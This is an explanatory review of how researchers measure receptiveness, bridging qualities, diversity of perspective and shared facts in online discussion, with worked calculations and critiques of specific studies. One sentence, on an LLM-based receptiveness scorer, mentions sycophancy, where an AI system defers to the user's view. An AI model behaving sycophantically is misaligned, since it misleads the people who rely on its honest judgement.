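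Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which gives researchers a fixed baseline for comparing future classifiers. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions, the annotation guidelines and its remaining data on how scores were distributed. Without the models, researchers can't use the archive to score other texts.

The more important check can be done without the service. If researchers kept the score for each text, and the texts still exist, new coders can read a sample and work out how often the score was wrong, as Gervais and colleagues did. For the finding about Congress, they would need tweets from each year since 2009 to see whether Perspective missed the same share of uncivil ones throughout. If the tweet-level scores are gone, researchers could still use a different classifier to test whether the tweets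 became ruder by its standard, but they couldn't establish how much of the original 23 percent came from Perspective's errors.

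## Can openness to opposing views be read from people's words?

A conversation can be free of insults even when nobody takes in what the others write. Cortico wanted to know whether people listen to opinions they don't hold, which a toxicity score can't measure. Several groups of researchers have therefore looked for words that express openness as well as words that express hostility.

"Openness" can mean three things: being willing to hear opposing views and weigh them fairly, using words that express this willingness, or being seen by others as open. A diplomat may sound open with no intention of giving way, and a blunt scientist may change their mind after an exchange that looked like a quarrel.

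Minson, Chen and Tinsley (2020), in *Why Won't You Listen to Me?*, measured openness to opposing views with an 18-item self-report questionnaire. People with higher scores were more willing to get information from senators of the opposing party, reported less mind-wandering during a speech they disagreed with, and judged arguments on both sides more impartially. These results suggest that the questionnaire works, but a platform can't ask everyone who posts to fill it in. Minson and Chen (2022), in *Receptiveness to Opposing Views*, also argue that openness develops over the course of an interaction and that the other person's behaviour strongly influences it.

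### A score trained on opponents' ratings

In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) define the term as the use of language to communicate a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. To measure it, they asked people who disagreed with a writer how receptive the writer seemed. They then trained an algorithm to predict the answers from the text, rather than deciding in advance which words should count.

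*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* describes the updated algorithm, which was trained on 2,860 short texts. Each writer replied to someone with the opposite view on either confrontations between police and minority suspects or the way universities handle accusations of sexual assault. Some writers were told to sound receptive, and others wrote naturally. Then 5,454 raters each read two replies from writers they disagreed with and rated how receptive the writers were, using a version of the 18-item questionnaire. Software counted features of each text, such as hedges and negations, and a regression weighted each feature by how well it predicted the average rating.

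The score therefore predicts whether an opponent will see a writer as open. This helps explain what Yeomans and colleagues found when they paired state and local government executives to discuss contentious policies. Partners considered executives with higher algorithm scores to be better teammates, advisers and representatives of their workplace. Partners' own ratings of an executive's receptiveness predicted the same judgements, but the executives' ratings of themselves did not. The algorithm's scores and the partners' ratings were based only on the executives' words, whereas the executives also knew what they had meant to convey. Speakers often misjudge which phrases convey receptiveness, and people who try to sound receptive tend to become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person said. The algorithm's scores are stronger evidence than the partners' ratings, since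 someone who likes a partner may rate that partner highly on everything.

To test the algorithm, the researchers checked how often it identified which of two replies a rater had found more receptive. It was right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 60.6 percent for predictions based on other people's ratings of the same replies. The algorithm predicts a rater's judgment as well as other people's ratings do, but people don't agree much about who sounds receptive.

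The algorithm's scores had a similarly modest correlation of 0.34 with the average human rating, which means they account for only about 12 percent of the variation in those averages. A single person's rating did about as well, correlating at 0.32 with the average of everyone else's, but one person's rating is much noisier than an average, so a score could do better than match it. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) reached 0.48 on the same texts with a scorer built on a language model, though its scores overlap with common measures of sycophancy, in which an AI system defers to the user's view instead of using its own judgement.

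The algorithm does better on discriminant validity than most of the measures that Li and colleagues audited. A model built to detect politeness picked the more receptive reply only 54.8 percent of the time, and a measure of positive and negative sentiment did so 54.2 percent of the time, so receptiveness is not just politeness or cheerfulness. When the researchers trained the algorithm on one of the two issues and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell only slightly, to 60.1 percent. This suggests that it responds more to style than to topic.

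### Scoring two replies

The algorithm uses ten features:

| Feature | Typical phrases | Uses per 100 words | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "I agree", "you are right" | 1.02 | +0.263 |
| Acknowledgment | "I understand", "I get" | 0.47 | +0.255 |
| Subjectivity | "I think", "in my opinion" | 0.76 | +0.047 |
| Hedges | "sometimes", "maybe" | 1.97 | +0.037 |
| Positive emotion | "great", "not bad" | 3.23 | +0.029 |
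| Reasoning | "because", "therefore" | 0.33 | −0.004 |
| Negative emotion | "terrible", "not good" | 4.45 | −0.006 |
| Disagreement | "I don't agree" | 0.16 | −0.023 |
| Adverb limiters | "just", "only", "simply" | 0.39 | −0.053 |
| Negations | "would not", "never" | 1.80 | −0.071 |

The published table seems to swap the example phrases in two pairs of rows. It lists "I understand" under agreement and "I agree" under acknowledgment, and it puts "maybe" under subjectivity and "I think" under hedges. The paper's text has them the other way round, as above. The coefficients within each pair are so close that the swap would hardly change a score.

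The researchers standardized the human ratings, so scores are in standard deviations of those ratings. It is less clear whether the coefficients multiply each feature's rate or its count. The published table gives uses per 100 words, but the documentation for *receptiveness* (2025), the free software that computes the score, describes the features as "tallied" in each text, which suggests plain counts.

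Suppose someone proposes closing a town's high street to cars, and two people object, in 24 words each, that shoppers would go elsewhere. One replies: "I don't agree. People would not walk from the car park. They would just drive to the next town and do their shopping there." The other replies: "I understand why you want this, and I agree about the traffic. But I think people would perhaps drive to the next town instead."

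By a hand count, the blunt reply contains one expression of disagreement, two negations ("don't" and "not") and one limiter ("just"):

−0.023 − (2 × 0.071) − 0.053 = −0.218

The receptive reply contains one acknowledgment, one agreement, one "I think" and one hedge:

0.255 + 0.263 + 0.047 + 0.037 = 0.602

These sums leave out the model's constant, which is the same for every text and so doesn't affect the comparison. The gap is 0.82 standard deviations, and more than 60 percent of it comes from "I understand" and "I agree". If the coefficients apply to uses per 100 words, the gap grows to about 3.4, which is half the range of ratings in the training data. That seems too large for two such similar messages, which is another reason to prefer plain counts.

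The reasoning coefficient is so small that giving reasons makes almost no difference to the score, although rational argument is one of the marks of good dialogue in deliberative theory. A reply could therefore score well without containing any argument.

### Does receptiveness spread between opponents?

If one person sounds more receptive, the other might become more receptive too, or might take it as weakness and argue harder. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* reports several tests of how the other person responds. It had 17,184 participants in all, almost half of whom supplied the texts and ratings for the algorithm.

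The evidence from everyday discussion is weak. In the forums of two online courses on government and education policy, students wrote more receptive comments under more receptive posts. Among students who disagreed politically, comments were 0.11 standard deviations more receptive when the post was one standard deviation more receptive. This may be partly because some threads are friendlier than others, or because receptive students seek each other out. When the researchers controlled for both, the figure fell to 0.06.

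The executives provide a better test, because the researchers assigned opponents to each other at random. Over five rounds, the 119 pairs exchanged written messages about the death penalty, public sector unions or police brutality. Partners' scores were unrelated in the first round, before either had read the other's messages, but their correlation averaged 0.30 across the later rounds.

The paper also concludes that the more receptive partner made the other more receptive. Partners who started lower rose by 0.14, while those who started higher rose by only 0.02. But this pattern could arise without any such influence. People with unusually low scores in one round tend to score higher in the next, and people with unusually high scores tend to score lower, because extreme scores are partly due to chance. If everybody became about 0.08 more receptive during the conversation, and this chance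 effect added 0.06 to the lower group's change and subtracted 0.06 from the higher group's, the lower group would gain 0.14 and the higher group 0.02.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with American liberals and conservatives. The researchers randomly assigned 729 writers to either a short lesson in four markers of receptiveness, with suggested phrases, or a text about a newly discovered fish. All of them then replied to a political opponent's statement, and those who had taken the lesson could win $50 if their message was among the 20 most receptive. Next, 2,328 people from the opposing side, who didn't know about the training, each read and answered one of these messages.

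The lesson raised the writers' scores by 0.53 standard deviations of the original human ratings, and the scores of the untrained people who replied to them by 0.07, about one seventh as much. The paper also reports these effects as 1.44 and 0.31 standard deviations of the algorithm's scores in the experiment. These figures are larger because the algorithm's scores vary far less than human ratings do. The smaller figures are better for judging how different the messages would seem to a reader.

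The researchers attribute 45 percent of the spread to imitation, as when "I agree" prompts another "I agree", and 38 percent to people using a different receptive feature from the one they had just read, such as responding to a hedge with an acknowledgment. They take the second kind of response as a sign of deeper engagement, but it is weak evidence, because someone who wants to be pleasant has many stock phrases to choose from.

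Readers' opinions of the writers changed more than the readers' own language did. Readers rated on a five-point scale how trustworthy, reasonable and likeable the writer seemed, and whether they would want to interact again. Trained writers averaged 3.07 and untrained writers 2.52. The difference was nearly the same in a second experiment with 1,787 people, who judged the messages without answering them. Training improved opinions of the writer's whole political side much less, with averages of 2.25 for trained writers and 2.17 for untrained ones in the first experiment, and 2.34 and 2.26 in the second. This smaller effect is statistically reliable only in the first experiment and when the two experiments are combined.

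In the last study, 2,337 observers read these exchanges and judged the untrained people who had replied. They rated those who had replied to a trained writer 0.09 standard deviations more favourably than those who had replied to an untrained one, and their view of the repliers' political side improved by 0.03. It is remarkable that a few minutes of training had any effect two messages later, but the effect is tiny.

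### Writing is where the words matter most

All these exchanges were in writing. In *Speaking Makes Disagreement More Constructive Than Writing*, Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans randomly assigned people who disagreed to speak or write to each other. Across the experiments, 1,576 people held 1,842 conversations on topics from the legal drinking age to reparations for slavery. People who spoke understood each other better, felt less conflict and used more receptive language than those who wrote. But receptive language predicted a constructive conversation more strongly in writing than in speech.

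A likely explanation is that a voice conveys openness through tone and timing, so speakers need to express less of it in words. The result suggests that the algorithm suits forum posts better than transcripts of debates or talk shows. It also means that people come across as least receptive in writing, where receptiveness matters most, since 84 percent of participants in the researchers' survey preferred to write when they expected a disagreement.

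### Jigsaw's bridging attributes

Jigsaw took a broader approach when it added experimental "bridging attributes" to Perspective. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reproduces its definitions of six of them:

- Affinity: the author refers to interests, motives or outlooks shared with others.
- Compassion: the author shows concern or support for other people's feelings.
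- Curiosity: the author tries to clarify something or asks follow-up questions to understand a person or idea better.
- Nuance: the author includes several points of view to give a fuller picture.
- Personal story: the author supports a claim with personal experience.
- Reasoning: the author makes specific or well-reasoned points.

Curiosity and nuance are close to receptiveness, but a comment can tell a moving story or make a careful argument without responding to anyone. The attributes describe how valuable a comment is more than how open-minded its writer is. Researchers have already ranked news comments by similar scores, as in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024).

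Such labels are hard to apply consistently. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), a project that involved Jigsaw staff, collected human labels for 11,973 news-site comments on six qualities, including curiosity, compassion and reasoning. These qualities are so rare that the team first used a model to find comments likely to show them. Anonymous online workers agreed poorly in two pilot studies (Krippendorff's alphas between 0.09 and 0.43). The team then hired two small groups of annotators in the United States, who worked part-time for ten weeks. They trained together, helped refine the definitions and met weekly to discuss difficult comments.

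The trained annotators agreed much more than crowd workers had on an earlier dataset of similar size:

| Quality | Alpha, crowd workers | Alpha, trained annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Alienation (treating opponents as inferior or less human) | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |
| Respect | not available | 0.489 |
| Compassion | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Reasoning | 0.314 | 0.435 |

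Even the best of these falls short of the 0.68 that Bianchi and colleagues required. The improvement may also overstate how much clearer the concepts became, because annotators who discuss examples every week develop conventions that other readers may not share. None of the annotators who described their politics placed themselves at the centre or on the right, which is a drawback in a project about bridging divides.

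The annotators also saw each comment without the ones around it. One comment that the paper gives as an example of curiosity begins, "Is France sexist because Le Pen lost", and goes on to ask whether it was the other way round. The writer may have been puzzled and wanted an answer, or may have been mocking the people who blamed sexism, and a reader can't tell which from the comment alone.

When Jigsaw closes Perspective at the end of 2026, its bridging scores will no longer be available. But the labelled comments from *Annotator in the Loop* are public, so other researchers can still train classifiers on them.

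### Listening leaves fewer traces than speaking

Every score so far needs a text, but a person can read an opponent's argument, think about it for a week and write nothing. Some researchers have therefore tried to study listening directly. *When All Speak but Few Listen* (Rojas and Eveland, 2025), part of a journal issue on listening, describes how Tariq Choucair divides listening into attentiveness, openness and responsiveness, and considers how to assess each across the many platforms where people talk. Responsiveness is the easiest to look for in text, since a reply may take up a point from the message it answers. Attentiveness and openness may leave no written trace. The paper also describes Ioana Grancea and Viorel Ţuţui's "listening incentive score", which rates AI tools for large-scale deliberation on how well they support listening, and reports that the tools evaluated did not do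 very well.

Researchers can also ask speakers how good listening affects them. Itzchakov and colleagues, in the same issue, ran three experiments in which people remembered, imagined or watched a conversation with a listener. When the listener was attentive, understanding and non-judgmental, participants said they felt more open toward political opponents. Their political attitudes didn't change. The evidence that they became more willing to talk to opponents again was inconsistent, and the average effect was 0.20 standard deviations. None of the experiments involved a live conversation, so they show how people respond to the idea of a good listener.

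These measures handle silence better than a text score does, but they depend on questionnaires or a researcher's judgement, so nobody could apply them to millions of posts. For now, the receptiveness algorithm is the most thoroughly tested measure that works at that scale.

### Stock phrases and changed minds

The algorithm's main weakness is that it credits phrases regardless of what they refer to. The earlier sentence about charming newcomers who should never get the vote could be reworded as "I understand why you like the newcomers, and I agree that they are charming, but I think they should perhaps not have the right to vote". The proposal is as intolerant as before, but the new version scores 0.53 when emotion words are left out, nearly as much as the receptive reply about the high street.

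The same phrases may not signal openness in other cultures and languages. All the participants in the receptiveness studies were in the United States, and the researchers acknowledge that results may differ elsewhere. Where people expect directness, a string of hedges might seem evasive, and a plain "I don't agree" might show that the speaker takes the argument seriously. An English phrase list weighted by American ratings can't measure openness in such places without new ratings from local readers.

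The score may also reveal little about what a writer thinks. In the training experiment, writers who had spent a few minutes learning phrases, with a prize for using them well, scored far higher than the others. It's hard to believe that they had become that much more open-minded. The paper says that it didn't directly address whether people's views became less polarized, and that people can show signs of engagement without changing their minds.

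The researchers have a good reply: a conversation partner can't read minds either. If someone resolves to be more humble but shows no sign of it, the other person has nothing to respond to. The training experiment shows that people think better of an opponent who uses receptive words, whatever the reason for using them. In earlier work on Wikipedia, Yeomans and colleagues found that editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors they disagreed with. A moderator trying to predict which disputes will turn nasty therefore has little need to know what the editors privately think.

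But the reply justifies the score only as a measure of how people treat each other, not of whether they listen. Most of the experiments also involved brief exchanges between strangers who had little reason to doubt that "I understand" was sincere. The authors suggest that receptiveness that seems fake could make the other person angrier in spoken conversation. To find out whether anyone reconsidered, researchers have to ask people for their views before and after the conversation, as Bevis and colleagues did.

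## How is diversity of perspective measured?

The measured diversity of a discussion depends on whether researchers look at the views people express, the views they see, or the views they reply to. Suppose a town's forum holds 500 comments in favour of closing the high street to cars and 500 against. The discussion as a whole is evenly balanced. But if the forum mostly shows people comments they are likely to agree with, a supporter may never read an objection, and people can be receptive to an opposing view only if they come across one. Supporters who do read the objections may still reply only to each other.

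The Leiden-led team meant its "diversity of perspectives" metric to cover the first two and its "mutual recognition" metric to cover the third. According to MilaNLP, a lack of mutual recognition results in echo chambers.

### Entropy and the choice of categories

A standard way to express variety as one number is Shannon entropy. Researchers sort the posts in a feed into categories, work out the share p of each, and calculate

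H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is in bits. If 90 percent of the posts favour closing the high street and 10 percent oppose it, then

H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits

Entropy measures how hard it is to guess which category the next post will belong to. With two categories, a feed split 50/50 scores 1 bit, the maximum, and a feed with only one view scores 0. A feed with 90% of posts in favour and 10% against scores between the two, because someone who always guesses "in favour" will be right nine times out of ten.

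The result depends heavily on the categories. Suppose one feed only repeats two party slogans, one for closing the street and one against, while another contains ten distinct arguments for closing it, such as air quality, children's safety and café tables. If the categories are "for" and "against", the slogans score 1 bit and the ten arguments score 0. If each argument is its own category, the slogans still score 1 bit but the ten arguments score 3.32 bits. Both schemes are valid, but the first measures whether both sides are heard and the second measures how much a reader has to think about.

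Some measures of diversity use categories that aren't views. Ecologists use entropy to describe the mix of species in a habitat. *Ecological metrics of diversity in understanding social media* (von Csefalvay, 2015) applies it to Twitter hashtags to see whether a few contributors dominate them. A hashtag with a thousand equally active users would score very high even if they all agreed.

Researchers also have to decide whether to label outlets or individual articles. Many studies of news give every article the average political slant of its outlet. *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a language model on 3,033 articles that raters had placed on a scale from very left-wing to very right-wing, then used it to score about a million articles that American outlets published in 2019. About 70 percent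 of the variation in slant was within outlets. The New York Times, for example, had both a left-wing columnist, Paul Krugman, and a right-wing one, Bret Stephens, at the time. Outlet labels therefore understated the gap between the articles that Republicans and Democrats read on Facebook, which was 53 percent larger when measured by article.

The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the expert ratings, up from 0.50 before training, so the model will still misjudge many individual articles. A left–right scale also reduces every view to a position on one line. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) and *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) instead use frames, the angles from which articles treat their subjects. An article can frame immigration as a matter of economics, crime or human rights. Frames pick up differences that party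 labels miss, but they don't separate opposing positions that share a frame. "Immigrants create jobs" and "immigrants take jobs" both have an economic frame.

### Comparing a feed with an ideal

Entropy is highest when every category has an equal share, which not everyone considers ideal. It also doesn't measure whether the views rest on common facts, which Cortico's definition of variety required. A feed that is 90 percent in favour of closing a street has the same entropy as one that is 90 percent against.

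The alternative is to state what the mix should be and measure how far a feed departs from it. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, take their ideals from Natali Helberger, a co-author who had set out what four theories of democracy would expect of a news recommender:

- In the liberal theory, people know best what they need, so a feed should match their interests, even if these are cat videos and celebrity news. It sets no target for the balance of views.
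- In the participatory theory, citizens need an accurate picture of society, so each view should get a share that reflects how common it is.
- In the deliberative theory, citizens should weigh all the options, so each view should get an equal share.
- In the critical theory, the media should challenge existing power, so the rarest views should get the largest share.

To measure the distance from an ideal, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, use the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a feed Q and a reference P it can be written in terms of entropy:

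D = √[ H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2 ]

The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose that 90 percent of all available articles favour closing the high street. Three possible feeds would then get these scores:

| Feed (for/against) | Entropy | Distance from participatory ideal (90/10) | Distance from deliberative ideal (50/50) | Distance from critical ideal (10/90) |
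|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 50/50 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 10/90 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0 |

Each feed gets a perfect score under one theory. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues don't rank the theories, and leave the choice to the media company. This is honest, but it lets a company choose the theory its feed already satisfies. The RADio paper points out that most recommenders follow the liberal theory without their designers intending it. In practice, the participatory measure compares a feed with the mix of available articles, so if the press neglects a view that many people hold, a feed can neglect it too and still get a perfect score.

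RADio also weights each item by 1 divided by its rank, since people often don't scroll far. If one of four articles in a feed opposes closing the street, that view has a 25 percent share by simple counting. With the weights, its share is 48 percent if the article comes first and 12 percent if it comes last.

A feed can be far from the available articles without being diverse. *D-RDW* (2025), which presents a news recommender, treats large distances as the aim because its dataset mentions some political parties more often than others. In the high-street example, a 50/50 feed is 0.38 from the available articles, while a feed made up entirely of objections is 0.87 from them, so maximizing the distance would produce the one-sided feed. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warned against this in 2020 and recommended changing the reference instead.

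The formula also doesn't account for how similar two views are. It treats "ban cars" and "ban cars at weekends" as no closer than "ban cars" and "build a motorway". The data that go into it can also be crude. RADio's Alternative Voices score is supposed to show how much space minority groups get. In the 2024 tests, Vrijenhoek and colleagues counted a person as a minority voice if the software couldn't link the name to a Wikipedia page. That rule would include obscure people from the majority population and exclude a famous campaigner for minority rights. *Democratizing News Recommenders* uses the same name for the difference between the frames in a person's recommendations and those in their reading history, so equal Alternative Voices scores don't show that two systems are alike unless both use the same definition.

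### Do opponents answer each other?

None of these scores depends on whether anybody replies. A simple measure that does is the E–I index, which *Is Twitter a Public Sphere for Online Conflicts?* (2014) uses for the diversity of a person's contacts. If someone has interacted with E ideological opponents and I allies, the index is

(E − I) / (E + I)

Someone who interacts with two opponents and eight allies scores −0.6. The index reaches its maximum of 1 for someone who interacts only with opponents, which is no more diverse than interacting only with allies. Such a person could well be a troll. The index also counts only people, so it doesn't measure how diverse their claims are.

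Mutual recognition is meant to be a more demanding measure. In *Twitter Is Funding Research Into Online Civility* (Young, 2018), Tromble gives the example of someone who argues for gun rights on Twitter, and asks how likely that person is to consider the claims of gun control advocates, and vice versa.

Hada and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They compared tweets about immigration with tweets about daylight saving time, a less political topic. Classifiers labelled each tweet as making a claim against immigration (or the clock change), making a claim in its favour, making neither, or being irrelevant. The researchers then looked at cases where a tweet with a claim received a reply with a claim:

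| Tweet being answered | Replies against | Replies in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Against immigration | 77% | 23% |
| In favour of immigration | 51% | 49% |
| Against daylight saving | 62% | 38% |
| In favour of daylight saving | 38% | 62% |

Hada and colleagues conclude that anti-immigrant views largely circulate in echo chambers, while pro-immigrant views face regular pushback. This describes what each side experiences, but about 66 percent of the claims were anti-immigrant, so both sides would have received about that share of anti-immigrant replies if people had replied at random. The actual share was 11 percentage points higher for opponents of immigration and 15 points lower for supporters. Both sides attracted like-minded replies to a similar degree, and much of the difference in how often they met disagreement arose because opponents posted more. The table is therefore poor evidence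 that opponents of immigration are less willing than supporters to hear the other side.

Also, only 70 percent of the tweets that the classifier labeled pro-immigrant actually were, which would make any difference between the sides harder to detect.

The bigger problem is that someone can post an opposing reply without recognizing the other person's claim. If someone tweets that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive, the reply "deport them all" counts as an encounter between rival claims, although it ignores the point about taxes. A sincere question doesn't count, because it makes no claim. Hada and colleagues themselves mention accounts that regularly post opposing replies without engaging in good faith. To measure recognition, a classifier would have to identify which claim a text addresses, even when the text isn't a reply.

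The team's user-level score, Fragmentation, is harder to interpret. It compares the views each person met in a conversation, through the tweets they replied to and the replies they received, with the views everyone else met. A score of 1 means no overlap. If Alice states a view and Bob replies with the opposite one, each has met only the other's view, so both score 1. Hada and colleagues read high scores as a sign of diversity and low ones as a lack of it. Nearly 70 percent of people in the immigration conversations scored 0.05 or less, compared with just over 40 percent for daylight saving. But people would also score 0 if they had all met both sides equally. In the news version of Fragmentation, a high score means that readers see different stories, and supporters of deliberative democracy want it to be low. A platform trying to improve its "Fragmentation" would need to know which version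 it was using.

### Measuring pluralism without a list of views

All these methods require someone to choose the sides or categories in advance. Hahrie Han, who directs the SNF Agora Institute at Johns Hopkins University, considers this the main obstacle to measuring pluralism. In Kramer's interview, *How to calculate the inclusiveness of online groups*, Han doubts that people asked two years earlier would have named Israel and Palestine as the issue most likely to divide American campuses.

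In March 2024, the institute and New_ Public, an organization that works on healthier online spaces, published an alternative measure called "dynamic polycentrism". It examines which users interact with what content, according to *How to measure the health of online communities* (Goudreau, 2024). A community is polycentric if activity gathers around many centres instead of one leader or clique. It is dynamic if the people at those centres, and their ties to others, keep changing so that nobody holds on to power. Han expects such communities to adapt better when a new disagreement breaks out. The measure uses interactions that platforms already record, so nobody needs to classify what members believe.

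This measures how influence is distributed, which can differ from how varied the views are. Han's best example is an evangelical megachurch that attracts 35,000 people a week and organizes them into self-governing small groups, for anything from Bible study to rock climbing. Such a church could score well even if its members agreed on nearly every political question. Han calls the idea a hypothesis. Testing it would mean scoring many communities now, waiting for unplanned disputes, and checking whether the high scorers held together better. The interview nonetheless suggests that people who build social products should consider optimizing for the measure, which seems premature.

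### Does meeting opposing views help?

A platform has little reason to raise any of these scores unless diversity benefits people. When the Twitter project began, Nava Tintarev, the computer scientist responsible for its diversity measures, said in Delta's *How to make Twitter conversations more ‘healthy’* that echo chambers might be a smaller problem than the team suspected. Tintarev wanted a tool to let users check their own "conversational health" and decide whether to change anything. Three large field experiments have since tested what happens when people's exposure changes.

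Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random group money to spend one month following a bot that retweeted politicians, organizations and opinion leaders from the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative on social policy. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

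*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) found a small benefit from offering Facebook users news from the other political side. In early 2018, 37,494 Americans completed a survey, at the end of which a random third were invited to subscribe to up to four liberal news outlets and another third to up to four conservative ones. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one. Two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. The gap between people's feelings toward the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller on the feeling thermometer if they were offered outlets from the other side rather than their own, or 0.96 degrees smaller for those who subscribed. For comparison, the gap in the American population grew by 4 to 11 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on the survey sample. On a broader index of affective polarization, the effects of the offer and of subscribing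 were 0.03 and 0.06 standard deviations. Participants' political opinions didn't change.

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy, while Levy found improved feelings toward the parties. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that the material also differed, since Levy's participants saw posts from news outlets and the bot's followers saw messages from political leaders and other partisans. A diversity score based only on political leaning would rate both feeds as equally improved.

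Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tried to reduce agreement instead of adding disagreement. They found that the median American user got 50 percent of their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups and 15 percent from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers then moved like-minded sources down the feeds of a random half of 23,377 volunteers. The average feed changed as follows:

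| Source of posts | Unchanged feeds | Altered feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Across these three categories, the entropy of the average feed rose from 1.46 to 1.58 bits. The maximum is 1.585, so by this measure the altered feed was about as diverse as it could be. Uncivil posts also fell slightly, from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what people saw. But Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Levy's effect is smaller than that, so this result doesn't rule it out, although they report that their sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of 0.019 standard deviations.

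One reason may be that few of the posts were about politics. The altered feeds contained about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but political content made up only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw. At that rate, only three or four of the missing posts would have been political. The researchers also classified sources rather than individual posts, so holiday photos from a political opponent counted as exposure to the other side. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what happens when someone reads a good argument for a view they reject.

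People's behaviour also worked against the change. Those with altered feeds became more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they did see, and less likely to do so with any given post from the other side. Facebook's software had a similar effect in Levy's experiment, where it showed people fewer posts from the outlets they subscribed to when those outlets opposed their views than when they were like-minded. Twitter users can also block opponents, and *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* identifies this as a cause of political sorting.

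## Can anyone measure whether people share the same facts?

People can read many opposing opinions and still disagree about the underlying facts, which is why Cortico listed shared attention and shared reality separately. In the town debating its high street, everyone may be talking about the closure, which is shared attention. But if supporters believe most shoppers arrive on foot and opponents believe most arrive by car, they don't share a reality.

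According to a blog post by musically-ut, Dorsey told the podcaster Sam Harris that shared reality was the percentage of a conversation sharing the same "facts", whether or not people agreed with them. By that definition, a thread would score 100 percent if half the participants quoted a false statistic as true and the other half quoted it to mock it. The definition measures whether people refer to the same claims, which is closer to shared attention.

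### Overlap in topics

To compare two people's attention, researchers can count how much each person reads about each topic and calculate the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aₖbₖ / (√Σ aₖ² × √Σ bₖ²)

Here aₖ and bₖ are the amounts the two people read about topic k. The result is 0 if they have no topics in common and 1 if they divide their reading in the same proportions. Suppose Alice reads three articles about traffic and one about football, while Ben reads one about traffic and three about schools. The top of the fraction is 3 × 1 = 3, and each square root is √10, so the similarity is 0.3. It would still be 0.3 if Alice's articles contradicted Ben's on every point.

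*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's website in autumn 2024. A randomly chosen group saw an AI-written answer, citing up to five articles, above the ordinary search results. Across 58 topics, the average similarity between two readers was 0.026 with ordinary results and 0.068 with AI answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that AI search can give readers more information in common.

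Most of this increase arose because more readers with AI answers had consumed something that the software could assign to a topic. A pair of readers counts as 0 if either of them had not. About 60 percent of readers with ordinary results had, compared with 89 percent of those with AI answers, because an answer counted as consumed once it appeared on the screen. Both readers therefore had something to compare in just over a third of pairs in the first group and about 80 percent in the second. Dividing the average similarities by those shares gives roughly 0.070 and 0.086, so among pairs with something to compare, similarity rose by about a fifth instead of nearly tripling.

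The paper's term "shared information" is also broader than what it measures, which is reading about the 14 topics that reached the most people. This reading rose by 69 percent, but almost all of the increase came from the AI answers. The share of readers who opened an article mainly about one of those topics was slightly lower with AI answers (35.1 percent) than without (36.9 percent). Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may leave out qualifications or favour particular accounts, so two people could read about the same topic and learn different things.

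### Overlap in news sources

Researchers can also compare where people get their news. *Networks of Audience Overlap in the Consumption of Digital News* (Mukerjee, Majó-Vázquez and González-Bailón) links two outlets if they share part of their audience, and uses a statistical test to discard overlaps that could be due to chance. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 300 visit site A and 200 visit site B. If the choices were unrelated, 30 percent of B's visitors, or 60 people, would still visit A simply because it is popular. An overlap of 90 therefore suggests a connection between the audiences.

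For Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* (2025), 9,482 American adults reported which of 30 sources they regularly used. These are the figures for the five most-used television sources, with people who lean toward a party counted as members:

| Source | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 57% | 18% |
| ABC News | 27% | 46% |
| NBC News | 24% | 47% |
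| CBS News | 22% | 39% |
| CNN | 20% | 48% |

The cosine similarity of the two columns is 0.77, so the parties look fairly alike on average. But a Republican who watches only Fox News and a Democrat who watches only CNN have no sources in common, even though some Republicans watch CNN and some Democrats watch Fox News.

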